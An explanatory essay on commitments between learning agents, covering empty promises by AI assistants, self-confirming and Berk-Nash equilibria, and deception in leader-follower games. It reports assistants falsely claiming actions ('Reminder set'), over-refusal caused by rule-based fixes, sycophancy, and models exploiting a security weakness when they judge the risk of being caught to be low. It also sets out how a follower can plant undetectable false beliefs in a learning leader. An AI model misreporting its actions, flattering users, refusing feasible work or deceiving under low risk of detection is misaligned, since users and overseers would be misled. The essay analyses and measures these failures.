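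The recipient may eventually notice that the promise is unreliable. If the provider's weights are right and it uses policy A three times in the same environment, the probability of three failures is 0.8 × 0.1³ + 0.2 × 0.4³, or about 1.4%. In the third environment, the probability is 0.7³, or about 34%. Three failures in a row would therefore be good evidence against the promise, but the recipient couldn't tell from them whether the provider had lied or misjudged itself.

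### What the recipient has to guess

Even an accurate promise leaves the recipient with some guesswork, because it gives a probability for one moment and the recipient has to plan for every moment before it. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Modeling Probabilistic Commitments for Maintenance Is Inherently Harder than for Achievement*, found that this matters much more for maintenance commitments than for achievement commitments. An achievement commitment is a promise to bring about a condition that doesn't hold yet, such as opening a shut gate. A maintenance commitment is a promise to preserve a condition that already holds, such as leaving an open gate open. The two are nearly the same planning problem for the provider. Zhang and colleagues argue that the recipient is the one who has difficulty with maintenance commitments. Other researchers had found it harder to coordinate agents through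 these commitments, but had assumed the difficulty was the provider's.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh return to the subject more fully in *Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic achievement and maintenance commitments* (2023), which explains why a provider doesn't just promise more detail. A provider that is still learning about its surroundings will revise its plan, so it may not know when the gate will open. It could list everything that success depends on, but the recipient usually couldn't observe those conditions or judge how likely they were. So the recipient gets a deadline and a probability, and has to model the provider's effect on the gate at all other times.

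In the main example, the recipient starts at position 3 in a row of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and loses a point for each step until it reaches either end. The left end is three steps away, behind a gate between positions 0 and 1. The right end is six steps away, with nothing in the way.

Suppose the gate is shut and the provider promises to open it by step 6. The gate can open earlier but not later, and a cautious recipient assumes that it will stay shut until step 6. Waiting for it would mean reaching the left end at step 7, so the recipient walks right and loses 6 points. If the gate in fact opens at step 2, the recipient would have lost only 3 points by going left, so it loses 3 more points by being cautious. The recipient's score also differs by 3 points between having the gate open all along and having it shut all along. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss from reading an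 achievement commitment cautiously is never more than this difference.

Now suppose the gate is open, and the provider promises only a tiny probability that it will still be open at step 4. The cautious recipient assumes the gate will shut at once, so it takes a step to the right. It prepared only for an immediate closure, so when the gate stays open, it expects the gate to remain open until after step 4 and turns back. At step 4 it is at position 1, and the gate shuts in front of it. By the end of the ten-step example, the recipient has lost 10 points and is still walking, whereas it would have lost 3 by going straight to the left end. The worst time for the gate to shut is just before the recipient goes through, so it depends on where the recipient is.

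Few recipients would rely on such a weak promise, so the example proves only that large losses are possible. Zhang and colleagues also tested promises that agents would have more reason to make, because they were the best ones for the provider, for the recipient or for both together. They compared five ways of filling in the missing times, using 2,500 random pairs of agents in each of four kinds of environment. The table gives the lowest and highest average losses, as a percentage of the difference between a condition that always holds and one that never does:

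| What the recipient assumes | Achievement | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| The condition holds for as short a time as the promise allows | 0.01–0.40% | 0.01–22.66% |
| The condition holds for as long as the promise allows | 2.69–38.08% | 4.80–50.00% |
| The condition is equally likely to change at every step | 0.01–52.79% | 0.01–9.47% |
| It changes at the time that would leave the recipient worst off | 0.01–0.40% | 0.45–15.02% |
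| It changes at the time that keeps the greatest possible regret lowest | 0.66–10.15% | 4.45–22.99% |

For achievement commitments, the cautious reading in the first row kept the average loss below half a percent throughout. No reading did nearly as well for maintenance commitments. Zhang and colleagues suspect that no safe reading exists, but they haven't proved it.

More detailed promises can help. In one of the 2020 tests, the provider gave probabilities for three points in time instead of one. This greatly reduced the recipient's losses under maintenance commitments and made less difference under achievement commitments. But the provider then has to stick to all three probabilities, which leaves it less freedom to change its plan when it learns something.

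These results all assume that the provider's figures are right. If the provider has overestimated what it can do, the limit on losses from achievement commitments disappears too. Suppose the provider promises to open the gate by step 2 but cannot open it at all. The recipient walks left, finds the gate shut at step 2, and has to walk eight steps to the other end. It loses 10 points instead of the 6 it would have lost by ignoring the promise. The extra 4 points are more than the limit of 3, and no cautious guess about timing would have prevented the extra loss.

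### Promises that nothing can carry out

Many AI assistants are in the same position as that provider. An assistant may offer to remind its user about the rent tomorrow, although it won't run again until the user writes to it. No policy available to the assistant could deliver the reminder. *Empty Commitments* (October 2026) measures how often assistants make such empty promises, which neither their tools nor their runtime (the software that runs them) can carry out. Anyone who knows an assistant's setup can identify an empty promise as soon as the assistant makes it, whereas it becomes clear only later whether a model will break a promise it could keep.

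A promise can be empty in three ways. In a capability failure, the assistant lacks the means, as when it offers to email a summary but has no email tool. In a temporal failure, the action is due when the assistant won't be running and it can't schedule anything, as when it promises a reminder about rent. In an agentive failure, someone else would have to act and the assistant can't pass on the request, as when it says a colleague will call.

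The researchers also counted two related failures. In one, the assistant falsely claims that it has already acted, such as by saying "Reminder set" when it has set nothing. In the other, the assistant makes a promise it could keep by using one of its tools, but doesn't use the tool.

They wrote or collected 293 requests that invite such promises: 93 for reminders and 50 each for monitoring something, arranging a callback, delivering something later and remembering something for the next conversation. They tried the requests in five setups. The first had no tools, and the second had basic ones, such as a clock and a calculator, that don't let an assistant do anything later. Each of the other three added one thing to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass requests to human staff.

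The main test used four open-weight models, which anyone can download. They had 8 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. With no tools and no information about their runtime, they failed in 45.9% of their responses, making an empty promise in 37.2% and a false claim in 8.7%. Failure rates for individual models ranged from 35.5% to 59.7%. In most of the other responses, the model told the user that it couldn't do what they had asked.

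Each added tool mainly prevented the failures it was suited to. The failure rate was 32.8% with the basic tools alone, 14.8% with a scheduler, 28.8% with a memory and 23.7% with human staff to call on. A model with a scheduler stopped making impossible promises about tomorrow but still offered to send emails. The rate of agentive failures also varied with the assistant's role, from 1.3% of promises by a general assistant without tools to 27.3% of promises by an assistant posing as customer support for a utility company.

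OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in only 4.4% of its responses without tools. It made no false claims in any of the setups, and usually told the user what it couldn't do. But the researchers also used GPT-6.1 Sol to judge every model's responses, including its own, and ran it under different settings from the other models. The human check on the judge covered only the four open-weight models, so nobody has independently confirmed the 4.4%. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and the other models is so large that some of it is probably real, but the study doesn't show how much.

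The human check also makes the 45.9% less certain. Two people labelled 300 of the open-weight models' responses without seeing the automatic labels. The automatic checker had caught 92% of the failures they found, but they agreed with only 69% of the failures it had marked. If the other 31% were all false alarms and the checker had missed no failures, the rate would be 31.5%.

The requests were also chosen to invite promises, and the researchers wrote about half of them because real chat logs contained almost no such requests. The models failed on 51.7% of the requests the researchers wrote, 26.2% of those adapted from commands to voice assistants and 12.0% of those from customer support. In a sample of chats from 2023 and 2024 with assistants that had no tools, the researchers estimate less than one empty promise per thousand replies, since few users asked for anything to happen later. Users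 who now expect assistants to follow up would encounter empty promises far more often.

### Three fixes and what they cost

A model that refused every request would never make an empty promise, so the researchers also measured over-refusal, which is declining a request that the assistant could have carried out. They tested three fixes:

1. **State the facts.** The model's instructions say when it runs, what it remembers and whom it can contact.
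2. **Give it rules.** The instructions tell the model to use the right tool at once for any later action, and to say so plainly when no tool will do.
3. **Check and rewrite.** The checker examines each finished reply, and the model rewrites any reply that fails.

The reported changes imply these rates for the open-weight models:

| | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Added over-refusal with a scheduler |
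|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| State the facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | 1.9 points |
| Give it rules | 5.3% | 10.4% | 8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | 0.8 points |

Without tools, the model can't carry out any of these requests, so it can't wrongly refuse any. With a scheduler, the rules made models decline reminders they could have set. Rewriting caused less over-refusal there, although it added 5.0 points in the setup with a memory. Rewriting's advantage may be somewhat exaggerated, because the same checker selected the replies for rewriting and scored the results, so it could miss the same failure twice.

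The researchers describe an empty promise as a mismatch between what a model believes about its runtime and what the runtime is. The first row of fixes suggests that missing information is not the whole cause of the failures, because a quarter of the responses still failed after the instructions stated outright that the model could not act between messages. Some of these models may know what they can't do and promise it anyway, much as the model in Okcu and colleagues' grid reported a wall and then walked into it.

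Rewriting doesn't get the reminder sent either. It never adds a missing tool call, so it turns a false promise into an honest refusal even when the assistant had a scheduler and could have kept the promise. This is still better for the user, who knows that no reminder is coming and can set an alarm.

All of these promises were made to human users, so applying the results to promises between agents is an inference. Models might promise less freely to another program, or that program might ask for a list of the model's tools before relying on the promise. If models do promise just as freely to other agents, an agent harmed by a broken promise could find it hard to tell inability from betrayal. Suppose two agents agree to put their money into the joint investment tomorrow, but one of them has no scheduler. The other invests alone and loses 2, while the agent that failed to act gains either way.

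## Why does experience not always correct a false belief?

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can compare what they expected with what they got. Suppose A and B face the joint investment every round, and each round's project is sound or unsound independently of the earlier ones. They sign a contract to invest together only if they think the probability that the project is sound is above 0.6, the point at which the deal breaks even.

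### Optimists pay to learn, and pessimists never do

Optimists start with an estimate of 0.9. How fast they change it depends on how firmly they hold it. Let their belief be worth ten observations, as if they had already seen nine sound projects and one unsound one. Statisticians write this starting belief, or prior, as Beta(9,1). After n rounds, s of them with sound projects, the estimate is

(9 + s) / (10 + n)

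If the true probability is 0.3, about three of the first ten projects will be sound. The estimate is then 12/20, or 0.6, and the agents stop signing. Each has gained 4 three times and lost 6 seven times, for a total loss of 30.

The order of the results hardly affects this loss. Five unsound projects in a row would also bring the estimate down to 0.6, and the loss would again be 30. The starting belief is equivalent to nine imagined gains of 4 and one imagined loss of 6, a net gain of 30, and the agents stop once their real losses have cancelled that gain. If they held the estimate of 0.9 as firmly as if they had seen 100 projects, each of them would lose about 300 before correcting it.

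This assumes that they can stop. Under a contract that binds them for 50 rounds, each expects to gain 150 but loses 150 on average. By the end, with 15 sound projects out of 50, their estimate is 0.4. They want to leave after about ten rounds, and each loses 120 over the other 40. They made the commitment honestly, but for most of the contract both know that it isn't well founded.

Suppose two pessimists put the probability at 0.4 when it is really 0.8. They value the deal at −2 each, although it is worth 2, so they refuse it. Because they don't invest, they never find out whether a round's project was sound. After 100 rounds their estimate is still 0.4, and each has forgone 200. If their belief also carries the weight of ten observations, seeing ten results with eight sound projects would have raised their estimate to 0.6.

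Bad luck can leave optimists in the same position. If the true probability is 0.7, the deal is worth 1 to each agent, but there is roughly a 6% chance that unsound projects will at some point bring the agents' losses to 30. They then stop signing and never discover their mistake. So agents who are free to refuse tend to correct overly favourable beliefs but keep overly pessimistic ones.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

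The pessimists are in what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines this as a situation in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when the players follow their strategies. Players' beliefs about what would happen if they acted differently can be false, because they never see anything that contradicts them.

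Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a slightly more general condition, which also covers false beliefs about a project. For a player i with no private information, it uses three quantities:

- σ<sub>i</sub>(x) is the probability that player i takes action x.
- Q<sub>i</sub>(y | x) is the true probability that player i sees consequence y after taking action x, given how the other players behave.
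- Q̂<sub>i</sub>(y | x) is the probability that player i believes this to be.

The players are in a self-confirming equilibrium if both of these hold for every player i:

1. Every action that i takes with positive probability gives i the highest expected payoff according to Q̂<sub>i</sub>.
2. Q̂<sub>i</sub>(y | x) = Q<sub>i</sub>(y | x) for every consequence y and every action x with σ<sub>i</sub>(x) > 0.

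A Nash equilibrium also requires a player to have correct beliefs about the actions it never takes. Because the two pessimists have the same beliefs and payoffs, we can treat them as one player who either signs or refuses. This player always refuses and correctly believes that refusing brings 0. Its belief about signing is false, but the condition on beliefs doesn't cover that belief because σ(sign) is 0. Refusing is therefore self-confirming, although a player who knew the truth would sign. The problem is worse with two separate pessimists, because if A alone learned the truth, B would still refuse.

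Given their beliefs, the pessimists would be unwise to invest once just to find out. A trial costs them 2 on average, and they would need at least six sound projects in a row before they wanted to sign. They think there is only about a 10% chance that the true probability is above 0.6. They would value knowing it exactly at about 0.07 a round, so even a trial that revealed it would take 29 rounds to pay for itself. Esponda and Pouzo note that, in earlier research, agents who act optimally can end up with false beliefs if experiments are costly.

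*Self Confirming Equilibrium and Lucas Critique* calls an objectively false belief a "superstition" and warns that superstitions about untried actions may last a long time. Players can correct some of them by reasoning. For example, a rival who stays away because a shop threatens a price war never sees what the shop would have done, but can work it out from the shop's payoffs. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out that self-confirming equilibrium doesn't capture this kind of reasoning, because it puts no restrictions on beliefs in advance. The pessimists can't reason this way about a project, because it has no motives that would help them predict whether it is sound.

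Agents would learn if they could see the results of projects they had refused. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) studies players who suspect that none of their hypotheses is quite right. He proves that more informative feedback shrinks the set of outcomes that can be self-confirming for such players. He found no equally simple rule for how their caution affects that set, so making agents more wary of their own models won't reliably remove bad outcomes. A wary agent might also refuse more deals and so learn less.

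### Settling on the least wrong hypothesis

Agents with a misspecified model can't learn the truth from any amount of evidence. Suppose A and B consider only two probabilities, 0.7 and 0.9, when the truth is 0.3. Experience will convince them of 0.7, the closer of the two, and they will sign every round, expecting to gain 1 on average but losing 3 on average. The results they observe contradict their belief, so this is not a self-confirming equilibrium.

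Esponda and Pouzo developed Berk-Nash equilibrium to describe such agents. Let θ stand for a hypothesis and Q<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) for the probability it gives to consequence y after action x. The following quantity measures how badly θ fits what player i observes:

K<sub>i</sub>(σ, θ) = Σ<sub>x</sub> σ<sub>i</sub>(x) Σ<sub>y</sub> Q<sub>i</sub>(y | x) ln [Q<sub>i</sub>(y | x) / Q<sub>θ</sub>(y | x)]

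σ without a subscript stands for all the players' strategies together, Σ means a sum over all actions or consequences, and ln is the natural logarithm. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is 0 when they are the same. Because of the weight σ<sub>i</sub>(x), a hypothesis is judged only on the actions the player takes. When players have private information, the full formula also averages over it.

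Strategies form a Berk-Nash equilibrium if every player i has a belief μ<sub>i</sub>, which assigns probabilities to the hypotheses that i considers, such that:

1. i's strategy is optimal given μ<sub>i</sub>.
2. μ<sub>i</sub> gives positive probability only to hypotheses with the lowest K<sub>i</sub>.

In the example, K is 0.34 for the hypothesis 0.7 and 1.03 for 0.9. The larger this difference, the faster the agents become convinced of 0.7. An unsound project is three times as likely under 0.7 as under 0.9, while a sound one is slightly less likely. When three projects in ten are sound, the odds in favour of 0.7 roughly double every round. After ten rounds they have grown about a thousandfold, and the agents are almost certain that seven projects in ten are sound, when only three are.

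Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the players' models contain the truth, every Berk-Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming. If the data also single out one set of probabilities for every action, including the untried ones, the equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. The games they study have finitely many actions and outcomes, and always have at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium, though players may have to randomise. Their main result is that if learning players' behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but they don't prove that it will settle down.

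One example is an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. The student's results vary by pure chance, so a bad performance is usually followed by a better one and a good performance by a worse one. An instructor who doesn't allow for this will conclude that criticism helps and praise hurts, and will criticise too much. Teaching more students makes the instructor more confident in this false belief.

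A wrong model doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. Esponda and Pouzo also describe a worker whose tax rate rises with income, but who thinks the rate is constant. If the worker takes the average rate to be the rate on the next pound earned, they underestimate the tax on extra work and work too much. But if they fit a straight line relating tax to income, without assuming that it passes through zero, they learn the right rate for extra earnings near their current income and work exactly as much as they should.

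Random experimentation does not always correct a false belief either. In Thompson sampling, a learner picks each action with the probability it currently assigns to that action being best. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) finds cases in which such a learner can end up in either of two Berk-Nash equilibria, each with a definite probability. Two identical learners facing the same problem could therefore settle on different actions by chance, each believing its own is better.

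### Can a language model get stuck this way?

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this theory to AI systems. Their main case is sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong. In each round, an agent either agrees or honestly corrects the user, and gets a reward of 1 or 0. Honesty earns the reward with probability p<sub>H</sub> and sycophancy with probability p<sub>S</sub>. The agent wrongly assumes that these two probabilities add up to 1, so whenever it finds that one kind of answer does well, it concludes that the other does badly. These numbers illustrate the four main cases:

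| p<sub>H</sub>, p<sub>S</sub> | An honest agent infers that sycophancy earns | A sycophantic agent infers that honesty earns | Behaviour that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Only honesty |
| 0.8, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Either one |
| 0.4, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Neither, so the agent keeps switching |
| 0.3, 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Only sycophancy |

If honesty is rewarded with probability 0.8 and sycophancy with probability 0.6, an agent with no false assumptions would learn to be honest. An agent that wrongly assumes the two probabilities add up to 1 can stay sycophantic, because it sees sycophancy rewarded 60% of the time and infers that honesty would be rewarded only 40% of the time. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only stable behaviour for this agent if honesty is rewarded more than half the time and sycophancy less than half the time. It isn't enough for honesty to be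 rewarded more often than sycophancy. The threshold of one half comes from the agent's assumption, so agents with a different false model would have a different threshold.

To test this, Xu and colleagues gave six language models questions such as "I think the earth is flat, right?" They describe the six as model families, although two are versions of Qwen and two come from OpenAI. The researchers instructed each model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" by looking at which answers had earned a reward. They ran ten trials of 50 rounds for each combination in a 10-by-10 grid of reward probabilities, and each model could see only its last ten rounds.

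The broad pattern matched the theory. When honesty usually earned a reward and sycophancy usually didn't, the typical rate of sycophancy was close to zero in all six models. When the rewards were reversed, it was close to 100%. Results varied widely when both usually earned a reward, and the models switched between the two most often when neither did.

These results are weaker evidence for the proposed cause. When both answers usually earned a reward, the models' behaviour varied widely, which Xu and colleagues treat as a sign that models were getting stuck in either sycophancy or honesty. But sycophancy earned more reward in some of these settings and honesty earned more in others, so a perfect learner's behaviour would also have varied. A better test would use only the settings in which honesty earned more.

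The short memory could produce the same behaviour. A model that has given the same kind of answer for ten rounds has no evidence in memory about the other kind, so it could get stuck even without assuming that the two probabilities add up to 1. Small samples make this more likely. If the model sees five results of each kind, there is about a 14% chance that sycophancy, with a reward probability of 0.6, will have earned more rewards than honesty, with a reward probability of 0.8. The frequent switching when both answers usually fail fits the theory better, but a model that tries something else after a failure would also switch often. Xu and colleagues assumed that training had taught the models to confuse satisfaction with agreement, but didn't measure whether it had.

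The second experiment concerned deception. A model could report a security weakness for a sure 10 points, or exploit it, gaining 100 points if it got away with it and losing 100 if it was caught. Exploiting it pays better on average if the risk of being caught is below 45%. In theory, an agent that considers only risks below 45% possible will keep deceiving, however often it is caught. An agent that considers only higher risks possible will never deceive, so it will never test its belief. If the agent considers both possible, honesty can last but isn't guaranteed.

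The models behaved much as predicted, but their instructions specified what they believed. The overconfident agents were told that the risk was under 10% and that they "rarely update this belief, even after failures". They kept exploiting the weakness even when the system almost always caught them. The pessimistic agents were told that the risk was above 90% and that safety was their highest priority, and they almost never tried to exploit the weakness, even when there was no risk. So the experiment shows that models follow instructions about beliefs and goals, but it doesn't show whether they form such fixed beliefs on their own.

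The third group had to estimate the risk from experience but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. These models deceived less as the risk rose, but often didn't stop completely when it was above 45%. The ten-round memory may again be part of the reason, because a model that stays honest for ten rounds no longer has any record of being caught.

Neither experiment included a promise or a second agent, so applying the results to commitments is an inference. For example, an agent might assume that if its deals usually succeed, working alone must usually fail. If its deals succeeded 60% of the time, it could keep signing them even though working alone would succeed 80% of the time. Xu and colleagues' preferred remedy is to build agents that cannot form dangerously optimistic beliefs. In the joint investment, an agent that could never assign a probability above 0.6 to a project being sound would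 never lose money, but it would also refuse every good project.

### When everyone is learning

When several agents are learning, the evidence keeps changing. In Esponda and Pouzo's model, each player assumes that the world stays the same from round to round. But Q<sub>i</sub>, the true probabilities that player i faces, depends on the actions of the other players, who are also learning.

Suppose the project is sound 80% of the time and there is no contract. Investing together is then worth 2 to each agent on average, while an agent that invests alone loses 2. A keeps a running average of what it has earned by investing. While B invests in 90% of rounds, A earns 1.6 on average when it invests. If B learns to stay out and invests in only 30% of rounds, A's average falls towards −0.8. If A attributes this fall entirely to the project, it will conclude that the project is sound only 52% of the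 time. It would then refuse a contract worth 2 a round, and B could draw the same false conclusion when A stays out.

In larger groups, these errors can depend on one another. *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (2026) studies networks in which each agent fits a simplified formula to the combined effect of the others' actions. The best formula for one agent depends on the others' actions, which depend on their own formulas. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each agent acts optimally given its formula, and each formula fits the resulting data as well as its simplified form allows. An agent that improved its formula would act differently and so change the data from which the others learn.

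A commitment makes the evidence steadier. If a contract binds B to invest, B's choices no longer affect A's results, and A's average return moves towards 2, the true value of the deal. A contract can also produce evidence the agents would otherwise never see. If a contract bound the two pessimists to invest for ten rounds, and eight of the projects were sound, each would gain 20 and their estimate would rise from 0.4 to 0.6.

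But the same contract narrows what the agents can learn. If some other use of their money improved from 0 to 3 a round, two agents earning 2 from the contract might not notice. They also learn little about each other, because B would invest under the contract whether or not B was trustworthy. If A sees B invest for 50 rounds and takes this as a sign that B will keep investing after the contract ends, A may invest alone and lose 2.

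Making a new commitment each round doesn't necessarily correct a false belief. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) models a party that publicly commits each period to how closely it will assess another's work. Society, including the assessor, is certain of a false value for one feature of the world and learns about another from the results. Because it never revises the first belief, the error can distort what it learns about the second. Its beliefs converge to a Berk-Nash equilibrium, which need not match the truth, even though the assessor can change its commitment every period.

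## What happens when one agent commits on a false picture of another?

Agents that invest together can check their beliefs about a project against its results. Their beliefs about each other are harder to check, because each agent reacts to what the other does and may gain by misleading it. These beliefs matter most when one agent commits before the other responds, because the commitment benefits the first agent only if the second responds as expected.

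### The leader, the follower and the edge

Game theorists call a game in which one agent commits first a leader-follower game, or a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who introduced it in 1934. According to *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017), the leader must be unable to go back on its commitment, and the follower must see the commitment before moving. Only one side commits, so two commitments cannot conflict.

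The earlier game in which a leader gained by committing to a coin toss was of this kind. Here is another, with the leader's payoffs first:

| | Follower picks Left | Follower picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader picks Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader picks Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up is again the leader's dominant strategy, so without a commitment the follower picks Left and each gets 1. If the leader commits to Down, the follower picks Right and the leader gets 2.

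The leader can do better still by committing to a mixture. Let p be the probability that it plays Up. The follower expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so it picks Right as long as p is no more than 0.5. The leader gets 2 + p if the follower picks Right and p if it picks Left. The leader's best commitment is therefore p = 0.5, the largest value at which the follower still picks Right, and it earns 2.5.

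At exactly 0.5, the follower gains nothing by picking Right over Left. By the usual convention, it breaks the tie in the leader's favour, and game theorists call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, justify the convention by noting that a tiny change in the leader's mixture can often break the tie. Here, committing to 0.499 still earns the leader 2.499. But the leader's payoff falls by 2 just beyond 0.5, so the worst mistake is to go slightly over the best commitment.

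### When the follower has seen only a sample

A follower can rarely observe the leader's probabilities directly. An attacker who watches a guarded building sees where the patrols went on certain nights, not the rule that assigns them. Suppose the follower watches some rounds and takes the share in which the leader played Up as the true probability. If the leader has committed to playing Up with probability 0.5, that share will be above 0.5 about half the time, and the follower will then pick Left. The leader averages 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5.

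A larger sample doesn't help. It brings the follower's estimate closer to 0.5, but the estimate still falls on the wrong side about as often. A leader that commits to a lower probability leaves room for error:

| Rounds the follower has seen | Leader commits to 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 (always Down) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.55 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 2.00 |
| 11 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 1.91 | 2.14 | 2.00 |
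| 101 | 1.50 | 2.14 | 2.36 | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| 1,001 | 1.50 | 2.45 | 2.40 | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| Knows p exactly | 2.50 | 2.45 | 2.40 | 2.30 | 2.00 |

These are the leader's average payoffs. The numbers of rounds are odd so that the follower never sees an exact tie. When the follower sees 101 rounds, committing to 0.4 earns the leader nearly the full 2.4. When the follower sees only one, the leader does best by always playing Down, since the follower can't misread that.

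Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, study a follower who has to estimate the leader's commitment from a sample of the leader's actions. They prove that once the sample is large enough, the leader's ideal commitment always earns less than it would if the follower knew it exactly, and that the shortfall does not shrink to zero as the sample grows. The theorem covers games in which the leader has two actions and the follower any number, provided that the ideal commitment is a mixture of the leader's two actions and the leader's payoff jumps at that mixture.

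Muthukumar and Sahai propose moving the commitment slightly inside the region where the follower gives the desired reply. This slightly lowers the leader's payoff in every round but makes a misreading less likely. The follower's typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of rounds it has seen, so with a hundred times as many observations the leader needs only about a tenth of the margin. They prove that the leader's shortfall can shrink at nearly that rate, even in games with many actions, if the follower has seen enough rounds for the size of the game.

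They also simulated random games in which a defender protects one of five targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. The ideal commitment did badly on average, because it was usually on an edge like the one at 0.5. The safer commitments did much better, even with very large samples.

A leader might instead gain from being misread. In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's examples, the players' interests are directly opposed, so any mistake the follower makes can only help the leader. The leader averages 0.75 against a follower that has seen one round, compared with 0.5 against a fully informed one. This advantage disappears quickly as the follower sees more rounds, and in general the most a leader can gain this way also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A leader that expects others to watch it for a long time therefore has little reason to make its strategy hard to learn.

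All of this assumes that the leader keeps to one mixture and that the follower knows it does. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies a leader that changes its mixture to exploit a follower that learns only from its own rewards. The leader first makes one of the follower's actions yield high rewards, then switches to a mixture under which that action is no longer the follower's best.

In the worked game, the leader could begin by playing Down. The follower tries Left twice, gets 0 both times, then settles on Right, which earns it 1 each time. The leader then switches to Up. Right now earns the follower 0 and Left would earn it 1, but Right's average stays above Left's average of 0. A follower that picks the action with the better average will therefore never return to Left, and the leader collects 3 a round. The followers in *Optimism as a Vulnerability* also favour actions they have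 rarely tried, so they would eventually test Left again, but the leader profits until they do. The rewards are real and the follower records them accurately, but it wrongly treats them as evidence about a fixed mixture.

### When the follower misleads the leader

The leader may also have a false picture of the follower. Suppose it doesn't know the follower's payoffs and must learn them by trying different commitments and watching the replies. An honest follower picks Right when p is 0.5 or less. A dishonest one can behave as if Up and Left together were worth 9 to it instead of 1. Left would then be worth 9p and Right 1 − p, so it picks Right only when p is 0.1 or less.

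The leader concludes that 0.1 is the highest probability it can safely choose and commits to it. It gets 2.1 instead of 2.5, while the follower gets 0.9 instead of 0.5. Somebody planted this false belief, unlike the pessimists' mistake about their project. The leader could play a thousand rounds without discovering that the belief is false, because every reply it sees is consistent with it.

A lying follower earns less while the leader is still learning, because it has to pick Left when Right would earn it more. Suppose the leader tries 0.5 first, then moves up after each Right and down after each Left, halving the remaining range every time. Over six trials, an honest follower earns about 3.5 and a liar about 2.8. The leader then settles on 0.5 against the honest follower and about 0.09 against the liar. From then on, the liar earns 0.4 more per round than the honest follower, so it makes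 up its earlier loss within two rounds.

Birmpas and colleagues worked out how far such deception can go. Let M be the leader's maximin payoff, which is the most it can guarantee itself however the follower replies:

M = max<sub>x</sub> min<sub>j</sub> u<sup>L</sup>(x, j)

Here x is the leader's mixed strategy, j is the follower's reply and u<sup>L</sup> is the leader's payoff. The theorem is that a follower can pretend to have payoffs that make x and j the leader's apparent optimum if and only if u<sup>L</sup>(x, j) ≥ M. The follower can calculate these payoffs efficiently.

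The easier part of the proof is that a follower who wants the leader to choose a certain x can respond to more tempting commitments in ways that hurt the leader. This fails only if some other commitment guarantees the leader more than x would give it. The harder part shows that the follower can do this with replies that fit a single set of payoffs, so the replies don't reveal the lie. A cruder liar might be caught. For example, if a follower picked Left at 0.2, Right at 0.3 and Left at 0.4, the leader could tell that something was wrong, because no fixed payoffs in this game would produce those replies.

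In the worked game, M is 1, which the leader can guarantee by always playing Up. The follower can therefore push the commitment down to 0, since the leader still gets 2 there. The follower then gets 1, the most it can get from any outcome. However, the pretended payoffs might leave the leader with several equally good commitments, and it might not choose the one the follower wants. Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can avoid this by giving up an arbitrarily small part of its payoff, unless the leader's own payoffs contain ties of a particular kind.

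How much this hurts the leader depends on how much the players' interests conflict. Here, the follower's favourite commitment also suits the leader fairly well. The harm is greater in security games. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, found that an attacker's manipulation normally leads a learning defender to its maximin strategy. The defender could have calculated that strategy without learning anything about the attacker, so it gains nothing from learning.

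These results concern what a well-informed follower could do. No leader can learn successfully in every game against a follower that responds strategically, but *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) finds that a leader with no information can still learn effectively against a fully informed follower in most games. Patience also matters, because a follower that cares mostly about the current round won't pick Left at a loss to win a better deal later. According to *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023), a leader that is more patient than the follower can induce truthful replies, while a patient follower can learn the best manipulation even if it starts without knowing the leader's payoffs.

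### Deciding in advance how to use what one learns

The main defence is for the leader to commit to a policy instead of a single mixed strategy. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes such a policy as a menu that sets in advance what the leader will play against each follower type it might identify. The leader can design the menu so that followers gain less by imitating another type.

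Suppose the leader in the worked game thinks the follower is either ordinary, with the payoffs in the table, or strict, with a true payoff of 9 for Up and Left. A leader that simply adapts will play 0.5 against a follower that seems ordinary and 0.1 against one that seems strict. Ordinary followers will then pose as strict, and the leader will get 2.1 from both types.

The leader could instead announce that it will play 0.5 whatever it learns. An ordinary follower can no longer gain by posing as strict, so it picks Right and the leader gets 2.5. But a strict follower picks Left, and the leader gets 0.5. If q is the probability that the follower is ordinary, the leader expects

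2.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 2q

This is more than 2.1 when q is above 0.8, so the leader should hold firm if it is at least that confident and otherwise settle for 0.1.

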